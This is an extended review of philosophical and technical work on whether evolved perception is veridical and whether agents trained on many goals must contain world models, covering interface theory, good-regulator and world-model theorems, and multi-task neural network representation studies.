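In a model, the modeller can compare percepts with world states directly. Nobody can do this in real life, because every description of the world comes from observation. Barton Anderson therefore proposes that perception is veridical to the extent that it groups things the same way as another method of measurement. If people sort stones by how heavy they feel, and a balance sorts them the same way, their perception is veridical relative to the balance. Dalla Riva adopts this idea and treats the task ecology as the other method.

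Anderson's standard makes veridicality testable, but the result depends on the measurement chosen. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour. A spectrometer distinguishes them, so perception fails by that measure. But perception agrees with an instrument whose three sensors match the three types of cone in the human eye. Anderson concludes that showing perception is *not* veridical would require showing that no set of physical measurements matches its groupings, which is close to impossible.

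This makes veridicality too easy. A frog that sees pools of middling salinity as green and pools at both extremes as red would also count as veridical, because its colours agree with an instrument that measures how far the salinity is from level 6. An interface theorist could accept that all perception is veridical in this sense.

The proposal works better if the measurement must also be useful for something besides the task that shaped the percept. A salinity reading also helps predict when the water will freeze and how well it conducts electricity. Distance from level 6 predicts neither, because very fresh and very salty water can be equally far from it.

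### Does truth explain anything about perception?

The psychologist Rainer Mausfeld would drop the question. In his view, an explanation of perception has to identify the internal principles by which the perceptual system turns physical stimulation into percepts, and calling those percepts true, or saying that they correspond to an objective world, adds nothing to the explanation. He argues that only a person, not the perceptual system, can be in error, because only a person makes judgements.

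Mausfeld thinks the interface theorists are attacking an idea that the best thinkers on perception gave up centuries ago. Descartes wrote in 1644 that the senses teach people what is useful or harmful to them, not what is really in things. Mausfeld also complains that Hoffman and colleagues never make clear what their "objective world" consists of, and so what it would mean for perception to correspond to it.

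If Mausfeld is right, neither the claim that perception shows the world as it is nor its denial belongs in the science of perception. His view doesn't rule out the two weaker conclusions, because we can state them without the word "true". For example, to ask whether a frog's percepts follow the order of salinity is to ask how two sets of measurements are related. Mausfeld allows such questions, but he keeps them separate from the question of how the perceptual system works.

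He also suspects that physical, architectural and computational constraints shaped much of perception, within broad limits set by natural selection. If so, we would learn less about real perception from showing which strategy has the highest payoff than either side assumes.

### The world that the models start from

The eleven levels of salinity in the frog's pools are an assumption of the model. An interface theorist can therefore say that the simulations show how perception would evolve in a world with ordered quantities, but do not show that the real world has such quantities.

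Hoffman and his co-authors deny that the world has the structure that people perceive. In his commentary for the Psychonomic Society, Hummel objected that if their theory were true, nobody could ever know it. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replied that no scientific theory can be proved, and that theirs makes predictions that could turn out false:

- Space-time is not fundamental, and physicists will find that it emerges from something deeper.
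- No physical object has a definite position, momentum or spin when nobody observes it.
- Physical objects in space-time therefore have no causal powers. This includes neurons, which cause neither behaviour nor experience.

As evidence, they cite methods from physics for calculating how particles scatter without starting from space and time, and an experiment on entangled electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart. But something can be real without being fundamental. Temperature, for example, emerges from the motion of molecules, and a thermometer still measures it. Experiments on entangled particles count against theories in which particles have definite properties before they are measured and cannot affect each other faster than light, but they do not rule out theories like David Bohm's, in which particles always have definite positions and distant particles affect each other instantly.

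This evidence is also independent of natural selection. If space-time emerges from something else, perception could still keep the order of distances within it.

Berke and colleagues point out that the simulations behind the interface theory also use ordered states. If nobody may assume an ordered world, Mark's foraging simulations cannot show that selection hides the world's order. The interface theorists could answer that they assume an ordered world only for the sake of argument. If selection would hide the world's order even in an ordered world, the order people perceive is no evidence that the world is ordered.

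This is a legitimate way to argue, but it fails if selection preserves order when goals vary and payoffs are smooth. The reply from flexibility therefore removes one reason to doubt that the world resembles what people perceive, without providing a separate reason to believe that it does.

Spatial perception may be the best case for realism, because so many actions depend on it. *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024) argues that brains need a two-dimensional map of their surroundings and a three-dimensional model of the space nearby, since each guides many kinds of action. The states that affect an animal's fitness obey the laws of geometry and physics, so the models have to respect those laws too. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) distinguishes tasks that need an accurate internal model from those where shortcuts are enough. It concludes that "fitness needs truth"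 in the case of vision, because vision needs an accurate model.

Both arguments assume that the world obeys geometry, so they cannot show that it does. A related argument assumes less. Suppose an animal travels between 20 places on flat ground. There are 190 distances between pairs of places, but a flat map can specify them all with 40 numbers, two coordinates for each place. If the effort of travelling between places varied arbitrarily, a flat map would almost never fit all 190 pairs. So if the animal's map correctly predicts the effort of many routes it has never taken, that is evidence that its surroundings are organised like a map, at least for travel.

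### What is the distinction a distinction in?

An interface theorist could accept this and say that only the payoffs of moving around are organised like a map, and that whatever produces those payoffs might be nothing like space. Similarly, a frog that tells eleven salt levels apart, and even ranks them correctly, has learned nothing about what salt is.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash use their Invention of Symmetry Theorem to make a stronger claim. They argue that although people find structure in what they perceive and can predict precisely how it will change when they act, this implies nothing about the objective world except that it has at least a certain number of states.

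Suppose a perceiver has four percepts, A, B, C and D, and pulling a lever always changes A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. The perceiver may conclude that the world contains something like a wheel with four positions. The same pattern would also occur if the world had a thousand states in no circular arrangement, as long as the states fell into four groups, one for each percept, and the lever always moved the world from a state in one group to some state in the next.

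The example shows that a regular pattern in perception need not copy the arrangement of the world's states. But the perceiver has learned something about how the world responds to the lever, as well as the minimum number of states the world could have. If the lever sometimes took the world from a state in group A to one in group C, the cycle would break down. Hoffman and colleagues themselves say that successful action requires the consequences of acting to be regular in the objective world.

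The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar problem in 1928 for Bertrand Russell, who had argued that people can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman observed that if any relations will do, any collection with enough members can be given any structure. Knowing the world's structure would then mean knowing little more than how many things it contains. A common reply is that the claim concerns actual relations between causes and effects, not relations that someone has merely defined. The lever supports this reply because its effects depend on how the world works, not on how anyone describes it.

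The argument supports only a modest realism about perception. We can learn from successful perception and action that the world contains certain differences and responds to actions in certain ways, but not what the differing things are like in themselves.

### Can past selection explain success at new goals?

No species has faced every possible task. Suppose a task consists of accepting some of eleven states and rejecting the others. There are 2,048 such tasks, including accepting all eleven and rejecting all eleven. A perceiver that tells all eleven states apart can do every task perfectly. If it merges two of the states, it can do only half the tasks perfectly, and if it has four percepts, only 16. An animal could therefore be very good at all its usual tasks and still fail at most of the possible ones.

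This seems to make human success at new tasks strong evidence for realism. People drive cars, read X-rays and, in the example from Berke and colleagues, replace a desk leg with a tree branch. If new goals were a random sample of the 2,048 tasks, a perceiver that merged one pair of states would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to do ten of them perfectly.

People's success at many different goals is weaker evidence for veridical perception than it first appears, because people do not choose their goals at random. They mostly take up activities for which they can already perceive what they need to. No sport, for example, depends on seeing ultraviolet light. People also design roads, tools and printed pages to suit human eyes.

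Many new goals also require only distinctions that a perceiver can already make. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues study a world with four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and three tasks: reporting the first digit, reporting the second digit, and saying whether the digits differ. A perceiver that can report both digits perfectly must distinguish all four states. It can therefore learn to say whether the digits differ, even if none of its ancestors had to. A perceiver adapted only to reporting the first digit would have to guess whether they differ.

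A perceiver that distinguishes all four states still needs a new response rule when its task changes. When it kept the rule for its old task, it fell short on the new task in all six possible switches.

Writing, for example, is only about 5,000 years old, but reading depends on seeing fine detail and telling shapes apart, which were useful long before. Chris Fields, another commentator on the interface theory, asked why people see every crevice in the bark of a tree when no task seems to require it. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash answered that people see fine detail only in a region one or two degrees wide, and that they can't switch off sharp vision when they don't need it. If so, sharp vision that evolved for demanding tasks is also available for reading or threading a needle.

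The line between old and new goals is not always clear. Dalla Riva notes that organisms partly create their own task ecologies. Human ancestors made stone tools for more than two million years, long enough for toolmaking to have influenced perception. Using a branch as a desk leg may be a new goal, but it involves the old task of judging whether a stick is long and stiff enough.

A better test uses goals that require distinctions no ancestral task required. If perception keeps only the distinctions that past tasks demanded, people should usually fail at these goals without help, and they do. They cannot see radio signals, feel a dose of X-rays, or tell some lights with different spectra apart by eye. Instruments help by converting the missing distinction into one that people can already perceive, such as the position of a needle or a number on a screen.

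Past selection can therefore explain why people succeed at many new goals and why they need instruments for others, even if perception does not show the world as it is. Scientific success is harder to explain this way. Another commentator, Gary Lupyan, argued that human perception may be true enough, since it has enabled people to measure the speed of light, estimate the age of the universe and discover planets around other stars.

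Hoffman and his co-authors replied that perception is broadly useful because it is adequately tuned to many fitness functions, not because it is tuned to the truth. They thereby concede that perception keeps the distinctions many tasks require, and they can explain why a scientist can read a dial, but not why different instruments agree. In the nineteenth century, physicists estimated the speed of light from the apparent shift of stars as the Earth moves, from a rotating mirror, and from measurements of electric charge. The results were within a few percent of each other, although no ancestor's survival had depended on the speed of light.

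This argument for realism rests on science, not on natural selection. Selection at most explains how people came to have senses good enough to read the instruments. An interface theorist can say that all three methods describe only the human interface, but then whatever lies behind the interface must have enough structure to make the methods agree.

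## Must an agent that can pursue many goals have a model of its world?

Researchers who build artificial agents have a similar dispute. A model-based agent plans by trying out actions in a world model, an internal model it uses to predict how its environment will respond. A model-free agent learns directly what to do in each situation. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. If he is right, an agent might master any number of tasks without learning how its environment works.

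Several theorems bear on this question, but "model" does not mean the same thing in all of them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and much else. One can even view a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, as implicitly containing a model.

### A model that is good enough for one task

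An agent with little memory may do best with a model that leaves out most of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. Their agents plan with value functions, which give each state a number for the reward an agent can expect from there on. To judge a state under a policy, the agent adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that may come next. This calculation is called a Bellman update:

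*T*[*v*](*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + *γv*(*S*′)]

Here *v* is a value function, *A* is the action the policy chooses in state *s*, *r* is the reward, *S*′ is the next state, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over possible outcomes. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and value function in those sets.

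Suppose a frog's jump takes it to a fresh pool with probability 0.2, a brackish pool with probability 0.5 and a salty pool with probability 0.3. If the pools are worth 0, 20 and 0 for laying eggs, the jump is worth 10. Any model that gives the brackish pool a probability of 0.5 gives the same answer, even one in which the frog never lands in salty water. Like an interface strategy, such a model can ignore the difference between fresh and salty water. Now suppose the frog also feeds in the pools, which are worth 20, 10 and 0 for feeding. The jump is worth 9 for this second task, and only the true probabilities give the right answer for both tasks.

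Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models. The true model is always in the set if the agent can represent it, and with enough policies and value functions it is the only one left. An environment with 11 states and 4 actions, for example, has 440 free transition probabilities. If the agent already knows the rewards, *m* independent policies and *k* independent value functions leave at most 11 × (44 − *mk*) of them undetermined, so four policies and eleven value functions determine the model. A single policy is not enough, however many value functions are added, because it does not determine what the other actions would have done.

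The value functions also have to differ in ways that rule out more models. If a third task's values are an average of the first two's, any model that works for those two already works for the third. Variety matters here for much the same reason as in the perceptual simulations. But even one task can involve many value functions, since an agent that plans several steps ahead compares many policies, each with its own value function.

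An agent too limited to hold the true model is like the frog with two colours. Grimm and colleagues show that if it fits the transitions it has observed as closely as possible, it may learn a model that gives wrong values, even though it could have held one that gives the right values. If its tasks are varied enough, no model it can hold will be right for all of them. Grimm and colleagues think value equivalence helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go with a model trained for planning.

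### Regulators that do not know their task in advance

Value equivalence specifies which models suit an agent that already plans with one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made the bolder claim that a good controller needs a model at all. They argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that their structures match. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but readers still disagree about whether it proves what its title claims.

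*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that Conant and Ashby's theorem does not show that a good regulator must model its system. Conant and Ashby measure success by how predictable the outcome is. A heater that never switches on would succeed by this measure in a cellar where the temperature hardly varies. Their proof also assumes that the regulator already observes the exact state of the system. They show that the best regulator does not need to act randomly, so its action depends only on that state.

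In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator first receives data about the system and stores a summary of the data. It then learns which task it faces and must act on the summary, because it no longer has the original data. The summary must be as small as possible without making any decision worse.

Suppose a frog's first data imply that a pool is salty with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8. If its only task is worth attempting when that probability is below 0.5, it can store 0.1 and 0.3 the same way. If it may also face a task that is worth attempting only below 0.2, it must store them differently. Wentworth proves the general case. If, for any two different sets of probabilities the regulator might arrive at, some possible task has different best actions, then the smallest adequate summary of the data contains exactly the probabilities it arrived at.

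This resembles ecological veridicality, with probabilities in place of states, and again any code works if it keeps different cases distinct. The result holds only if the regulator makes perfect decisions and has a reason to keep the summary small, since with unlimited memory it could store the raw data instead. The summary contains the regulator's information about the system's state, so it is not a world model in the sense that matters for planning unless that state includes the laws by which the system changes.

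### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about how the environment responds to actions. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. They also assume that the agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and does not choose its actions at random.

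A goal in their framework is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state eventually or at the next step. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the highest possible.

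Anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The proof uses goals that force the agent to compare probabilities. Suppose a stiff door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it, and closes again afterwards. To achieve its goal, the robot must first turn left or right, then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than *k* times. The robot can always get back to the door, so after the turn its success depends only on the number of openings. It should therefore choose the turn that goes with the more probable result.

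| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left |

As *k* rises, a perfect robot switches from right to left at 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. It would switch at the same point if the door opened with any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes instead of ten, a switch at 30 would narrow the range to 0.296–0.306. Each push adds two subgoals, so greater precision requires deeper goals.

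A robot that needs only half the best possible success rate could turn either way when *k* is 2 or 3, because the worse option is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It must choose the better option when *k* is 1 or 4, so the observer knows only that it will switch at 2, 3 or 4.

The bound shows that depth can make up for unreliability. When *P* is 0.3, an agent within 10 percent of the best success rate reveals *P* to within about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best rate reveals it to within about 0.065 at depth 1,001. For a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts, however, the bound at depth 101 allows an error of more than four times the true probability, even for a perfect agent. Agents may therefore fail to learn about rare transitions, much as simulated organisms in the perceptual models merged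 states whose differences seldom mattered.

The goals in this proof come close to testing the agent directly on the probabilities, which makes the conclusion less surprising. Richens and colleagues need only about *n* of these goals for each transition, and they expect that other sets of tasks would also work. Comparing chances of success is a realistic requirement, since the maintenance robot has to do it when deciding whether to attempt the repair. But a rough estimate would usually be enough for that decision, and an agent could handle many ordinary tasks without being able to tell 30 openings in 100 from 31.

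They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For those with the most experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 when the maximum goal depth was 10 and 0.031 when it was 600. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the method still worked. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but not that a model-free agent would acquire one.

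### Goals that take a single step

Richens and colleagues prove that no similar result holds for agents that pursue only immediate goals, which they must achieve right after their first action. Even if an agent chooses perfectly for every such goal, its choices put no limits on any single transition probability. They show that the chosen action is at least as likely to succeed as the others, but all the actions could still have the same effect, making every choice a tie.

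An agent with one-step goals has to know which action is best for each goal, but it doesn't need to know how likely that action is to succeed. For example, a frog that reaches a pool with 90 percent of its long jumps and 20 percent of its short ones should choose the long jump, and so should a frog whose success rates are 50 and 40 percent.

The number of steps in a goal matters less, though, than whether the agent has to compare an unknown probability with a fixed number. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that can bet on an outcome or take a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If the frog would rather bet on its jump than take a ticket with a 40 percent chance, but not one with a 60 percent chance, its success rate must be between those figures, even though the jump is a single step. The repeated attempts in the deeper goals of the 2025 theorem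 require the same kind of comparison.

### Agents that withstand changes in their environment

The sparrow in Angelucci and colleagues' argument had a single goal in a changing environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem about such agents. The agent has a fixed objective and makes one decision, which does not affect the environment. Before it decides, something may change a variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

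If the agent decides perfectly after every such change and every random mixture of such changes, its decisions determine a complete causal model of everything that influences its payoff. The model specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. The only exceptions are finely balanced environments in which some variable never affects the average payoff.

As before, the proof uses the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a pool is fresh with probability 0.8 when a stream runs into it and 0.3 when the stream is dry, and the stream runs half the time. The frog scores 1 for entering the pool if it is fresh, −1 if it is salty, and 0 for staying out. It cannot test the water first. It knows that someone has either opened a sluice to make the stream run, with probability *q*, or poured in enough salt to make the pool salty for certain. Entering is worthwhile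 if 0.8*q* is above 0.5, so a perfect frog starts entering when *q* passes 0.625. An observer can work out the 0.8 from that switching point.

Now suppose the stream and the fresh water tend to occur together, but the stream does not affect the pool. Opening the sluice would then leave the chance that the pool is fresh at its usual 0.55, and the frog should enter only when *q* is above 0.91. A frog that knew only the correlation could not tell which rule to follow.

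If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than perfect, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the loss, and an observer may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

An agent needs more causal knowledge to withstand such changes than to pursue many goals in a stable environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each overall state, even without knowing how the features of that state affect one another. In a marsh where nobody interferes, it is enough for the frog to know that running streams and fresh pools go together.

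The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, which is very demanding. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have only part of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This is less of a problem, because an agent that copes without being told would also cope if told, so the theorem applies to it too. But the theorem does not apply to an animal that adjusts by trial and error after each change, as the frog does when it learns a new preference for the colours it already sees.

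### Agents that cannot see everything

The 2025 theorem requires the agent to see the full state of its environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, allowing random choice if *δ* is below a half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options always achieves at least half the best success rate, so meeting a weaker standard of competence might reveal nothing about whether an agent has a world model.

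Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random. A perfect robot could aim either for the door to open on one push or for it to stay shut for several pushes in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3, it stays shut for three pushes with probability 0.343 and for four with probability 0.240. The robot therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. From these two choices, an observer can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.28 and 0.32.

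The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and there is no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required attempts, and it may succeed without ever knowing that it has. But it still has to know the probabilities to make the first choice well. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long, and that an agent with goals about its own observations would not need to know the underlying world.

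Nayebi approaches limited information differently. The tasks are bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions, and the agent only has to do well on average. Its regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses. If the better bet wins with probability 0.8, always choosing the worse one gives a regret of 75 percent. An average regret of 5 percent on such bets therefore means the agent chooses wrongly about 7 percent of the time. With ordinary bets, even perfect choices show only whether each probability is above or below one half, so Nayebi adds the lotteries.

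This leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose a pool looks the same to a frog on two occasions, but earlier events make food likely on the first and unlikely on the second. If the right bets are opposite and each wins with probability 0.8, a frog whose memory does not distinguish the two occasions has an average regret of at least 37.5 percent on them. Dalla Riva's argument about states that share a percept works the same way, except that here the agent fails to distinguish two pasts instead of two states.

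Nayebi also proves that agents with almost no regret on the same bets, and no unnecessary memories, must draw the same distinctions, although they may encode them differently. They need not draw distinctions that the bets never test. Even exact transition probabilities leave some questions open. If two kinds of jump each succeed half the time, the probabilities do not settle whether the second would have worked when the first failed.

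### In what sense does the agent contain a model?

The two theorems by Richens and his co-authors show that an observer who knew the agent's whole policy could work out the transition probabilities or the causal model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

An agent could satisfy the theorem with a table that lists what to do for every goal. No single entry would look like a probability, and an observer would have to compare many entries to work one out. But with 20 states, 5 actions and 100 attempts per goal, the table would need about 200,000 entries for the goals used in the proof alone, whereas a model of the same environment has 1,900 free probabilities. An agent with limited memory would do better to store something closer to the model.

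Wentworth's theorem has an extra premise, that the agent keeps the smallest adequate summary. The theorem can therefore show what information the agent stores, though not how the agent encodes it. Nayebi's memory theorem shows that some of the agent's internal states must differ. Neither theorem shows that the agent must have separate, readable parts for separate features of the world.

In the weakest sense of "model", an agent has a model if an observer can interpret it as having one. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an observer can still interpret any agent that manages a regulation task as having a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that someone could attribute beliefs and desires even to an agent that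 acts entirely at random. Recovering a model from behaviour is a stricter test, because the recovered probabilities have to match the real ones.

They also suggest how world models might have evolved. If animals had to solve many-step tasks at the first attempt because failure could kill them, only those with good models would do well, so world models could evolve without a special pressure such as a complex social life. This is plausible, but the theorem shows only what a competent animal must have, not that selection produces such competence. Most populations in Dalla Riva's simulations fell short of the best strategy.

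An interface theorist can accept all these theorems. If the states in them are the agent's own percepts, the recovered model predicts how those percepts will change when the agent acts. Hoffman and colleagues already grant that people can predict such changes precisely.

When applied to states of the world itself, the 2025 theorem and its extension by Cifuentes assume that the agent can receive goals that refer to those states. A frog doesn't receive goals that refer to salinity. It has hunger and an urge to lay eggs, and it sees red and green pools, though whether its eggs survive depends on how salty the pool is. A frog that has to reach red pools needs to know how its jumps change the colours it sees. It needs to know more than this only if some of its tasks require it to treat two red pools differently.

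## Do networks trained on many tasks represent the world more faithfully?

The theorems about general agents do not show what learning will produce, but experiments on neural networks can test this. Researchers build a small world whose hidden variables they know, train networks on different numbers of tasks about it, and measure how well the networks' internal activity reflects those variables.

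### Yes-or-no tasks about five hidden variables

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) used feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. Each stimulus had five hidden variables, comparable to the colour and shape of a berry. A separate network scrambled these variables into a pattern with about 190 dimensions, which was the only input the trained network received. For each task, a flat boundary was drawn at random through the space of the five variables, and the network had to say which side a stimulus lay on.

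To measure fidelity, Johnston and Fusi fitted a decoder, a weighted sum of the network's units, to recover one hidden variable from stimuli in half of the space. They then tested it on the other half. The decoder can succeed there only if the network represents the variable the same way in both halves, so this test is stricter than checking whether the network distinguishes between states.

When the network was trained on one task, its activity collapsed onto a single line that carried little information besides the answer. With two tasks, it kept two mixtures of the five variables. With nine, the decoder explained more than 80 percent of the variation in the untried half. It took 14 tasks to reach that level when each task applied to only part of the space. Networks trained by reinforcement learning developed similar representations.

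The kind of task mattered as much as the number. Johnston and Fusi also divided the range of each variable into two or three parts and randomly labeled each resulting cell "yes" or "no". Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not recover the hidden variables. This fits what Berke and colleagues expected of many tasks with "jumpy" payoffs. But networks trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks still recovered the variables well when 45 grid tasks were added.

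The flat boundaries make these results less useful against the interface theory. If a task accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, its payoff never both rises and falls along any one variable. Interface theorists consider payoffs with this property rare.

The results also depend on how the networks learn. The network could have left the variables scrambled, because the scrambled input already had so many dimensions that a weighted sum of its units could do the flat-boundary tasks well. Johnston and Fusi attribute the unscrambling to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. This strengthens the patterns of activity that the tasks have in common. Flat-boundary tasks on five variables share about five dimensions of activity, however many tasks there are, whereas random grid tasks share almost nothing.

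### How many tasks are enough?

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a related result for agents that gather noisy evidence over time. If such an agent gives the best possible probability for each answer, its internal state must contain the best estimate of all the hidden variables. The result requires at least as many tasks as hidden variables, and the tasks' decision boundaries must face in enough different directions to involve every variable.

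The proof treats each probability as a distance. Suppose a pool's salinity and temperature each run from −0.5 to 0.5, and the frog takes 20 readings with a standard error of 0.2 each. Their average then has a standard error of about 0.045. If the frog gives an 84 percent chance that salinity is above zero, its estimate of salinity must be about one standard error above zero, or 0.045. If it also gives a 50 percent chance that salinity and temperature add up to more than zero, its estimate of temperature must be −0.045, so the two probabilities determine both estimates.

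Without noise, the frog would be certain of both answers, and its certainty would show only which side of each boundary the pool was on. The theorem therefore requires some noise. In the experiments, extra noise could even make up for having fewer tasks. Networks trained on three tasks with more noise recovered the variables as well as networks trained on about twelve tasks with less noise.

An observer can recover the variables only up to a linear change. The network need not have separate units for salinity and temperature, and in these experiments single units typically responded to both, so the observer has to find the right weighted sums of units. A linear change preserves the order of states along any straight line, but it can tilt the axes and stretch one more than another. With many more random tasks than variables, the directions for different variables become nearly perpendicular,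 so the tilt mostly disappears. The recovered values are also the agent's estimates, so they include the error in its evidence.

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on recurrent networks, which carry information forward in time, and on small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. With two hidden variables, they fitted a decoder to three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. In recurrent networks, the decoder explained 96 percent of the variation in that quarter, compared with 97 percent when they fitted it to the whole space. Transformers did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as variables, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks.

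These networks perform every task on each stimulus at once, whereas a frog feeds at one time and lays eggs at another. When Johnston and Fusi gave feedback on only one task per stimulus, the number of tasks needed rose from nine to 14. But Vafidis and colleagues point out that networks typically do not separate the variables in this way when they receive the current task along with the stimulus and do one task at a time. Such a network can process the stimulus differently for each task, much like an animal that adjusts its perception to its current task.

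### Different questions about the same cities

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses a map of 5,075 real cities as the hidden world. Transformers saw only arbitrary city codes and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross.

Park compared networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. For example, the distance task produced thread-like shapes, and the angle task produced a curved sheet. When each network was trained on two or three tasks, the average score between networks rose to about 0.85 in the middle layers, even though Park compared only networks with no task in common. Most single-task networks had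 also learned their tasks well, so better performance does not explain the rise.

Two networks can have similar representations that are both inaccurate, but Park could also compare the representations with the actual map. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation among the cities' representations formed a recognisable world map, although the network had never received any coordinates.

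The distance task shows that the information a task requires does not determine how a network represents that information. The distances between all pairs of points on a flat map fix its layout except for position, rotation and reflection. The task therefore requires nearly complete knowledge of the map, yet networks trained on it alone had representations least like those of the other networks.

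In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers or about permutations, which are orderings of a list. They tested whether a linear decoder could read off properties that the network never had to report. For whole numbers, the share of variation the decoder explained rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with 16. For permutations, it rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, then fell to 0.301 with 16. An untrained network scored 0.215, so training on a single permutation task did not improve the score.

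The gains are modest, and a simpler type of network showed no such trend on whole numbers. Total training was the same in every condition, so networks trained on 16 tasks had about a sixteenth as much practice on each task as networks trained on a single task. This makes the rise more impressive, but the dip at 16 tasks may reflect a lack of practice.

### Do large models converge on one representation?

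*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One explanation it offers, the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that the more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them.

Each new task rules out perceptual strategies that merge states the task requires a system to tell apart, but it does not rule out scrambled codes. Huh and colleagues also expect convergence because larger networks are more likely to find the best solution and because training favours simple solutions. They concede that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

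Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks in a benchmark represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 captions and the matching pictures. For each caption and its picture, they checked how many of the ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among the ten nearest in the other. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. This means they shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

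This trend does not isolate the effect of tasks, because better language models also tend to be larger and trained on more data. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images to captions, offers a closer comparison. After further training on image classification alone, its representations became less similar to those of language models. That fits the hypothesis, but CLIP's original training used language, so any further training without language might have had the same effect.

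Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size also distorts some of the measurements. If two networks respond to 1,024 inputs with unrelated random noise, their expected CKA score is about 0.2 when each has 256 units and about 0.8 when each has 4,096. Deeper networks also have an advantage when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because they have more pairs.

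Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which picture went with which caption and measuring how much agreement remained by chance. The correction lowered the correlation between language models' ability and their CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. When agreement was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable language models therefore matched those of vision models more closely in which items were near each other, but not in how far apart the items were. This problem is less likely to affect Park's result, because all the networks in that study had the same design.

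The surviving agreement resembles Edelman's expectation that perceived similarity would match the world over short distances but not between very different things. It is not yet clear that distance explains why this agreement survives. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a 2026 paper on the critiques, notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Neighbour scores use only the identity of the closest items, while CKA uses the strength of every similarity.

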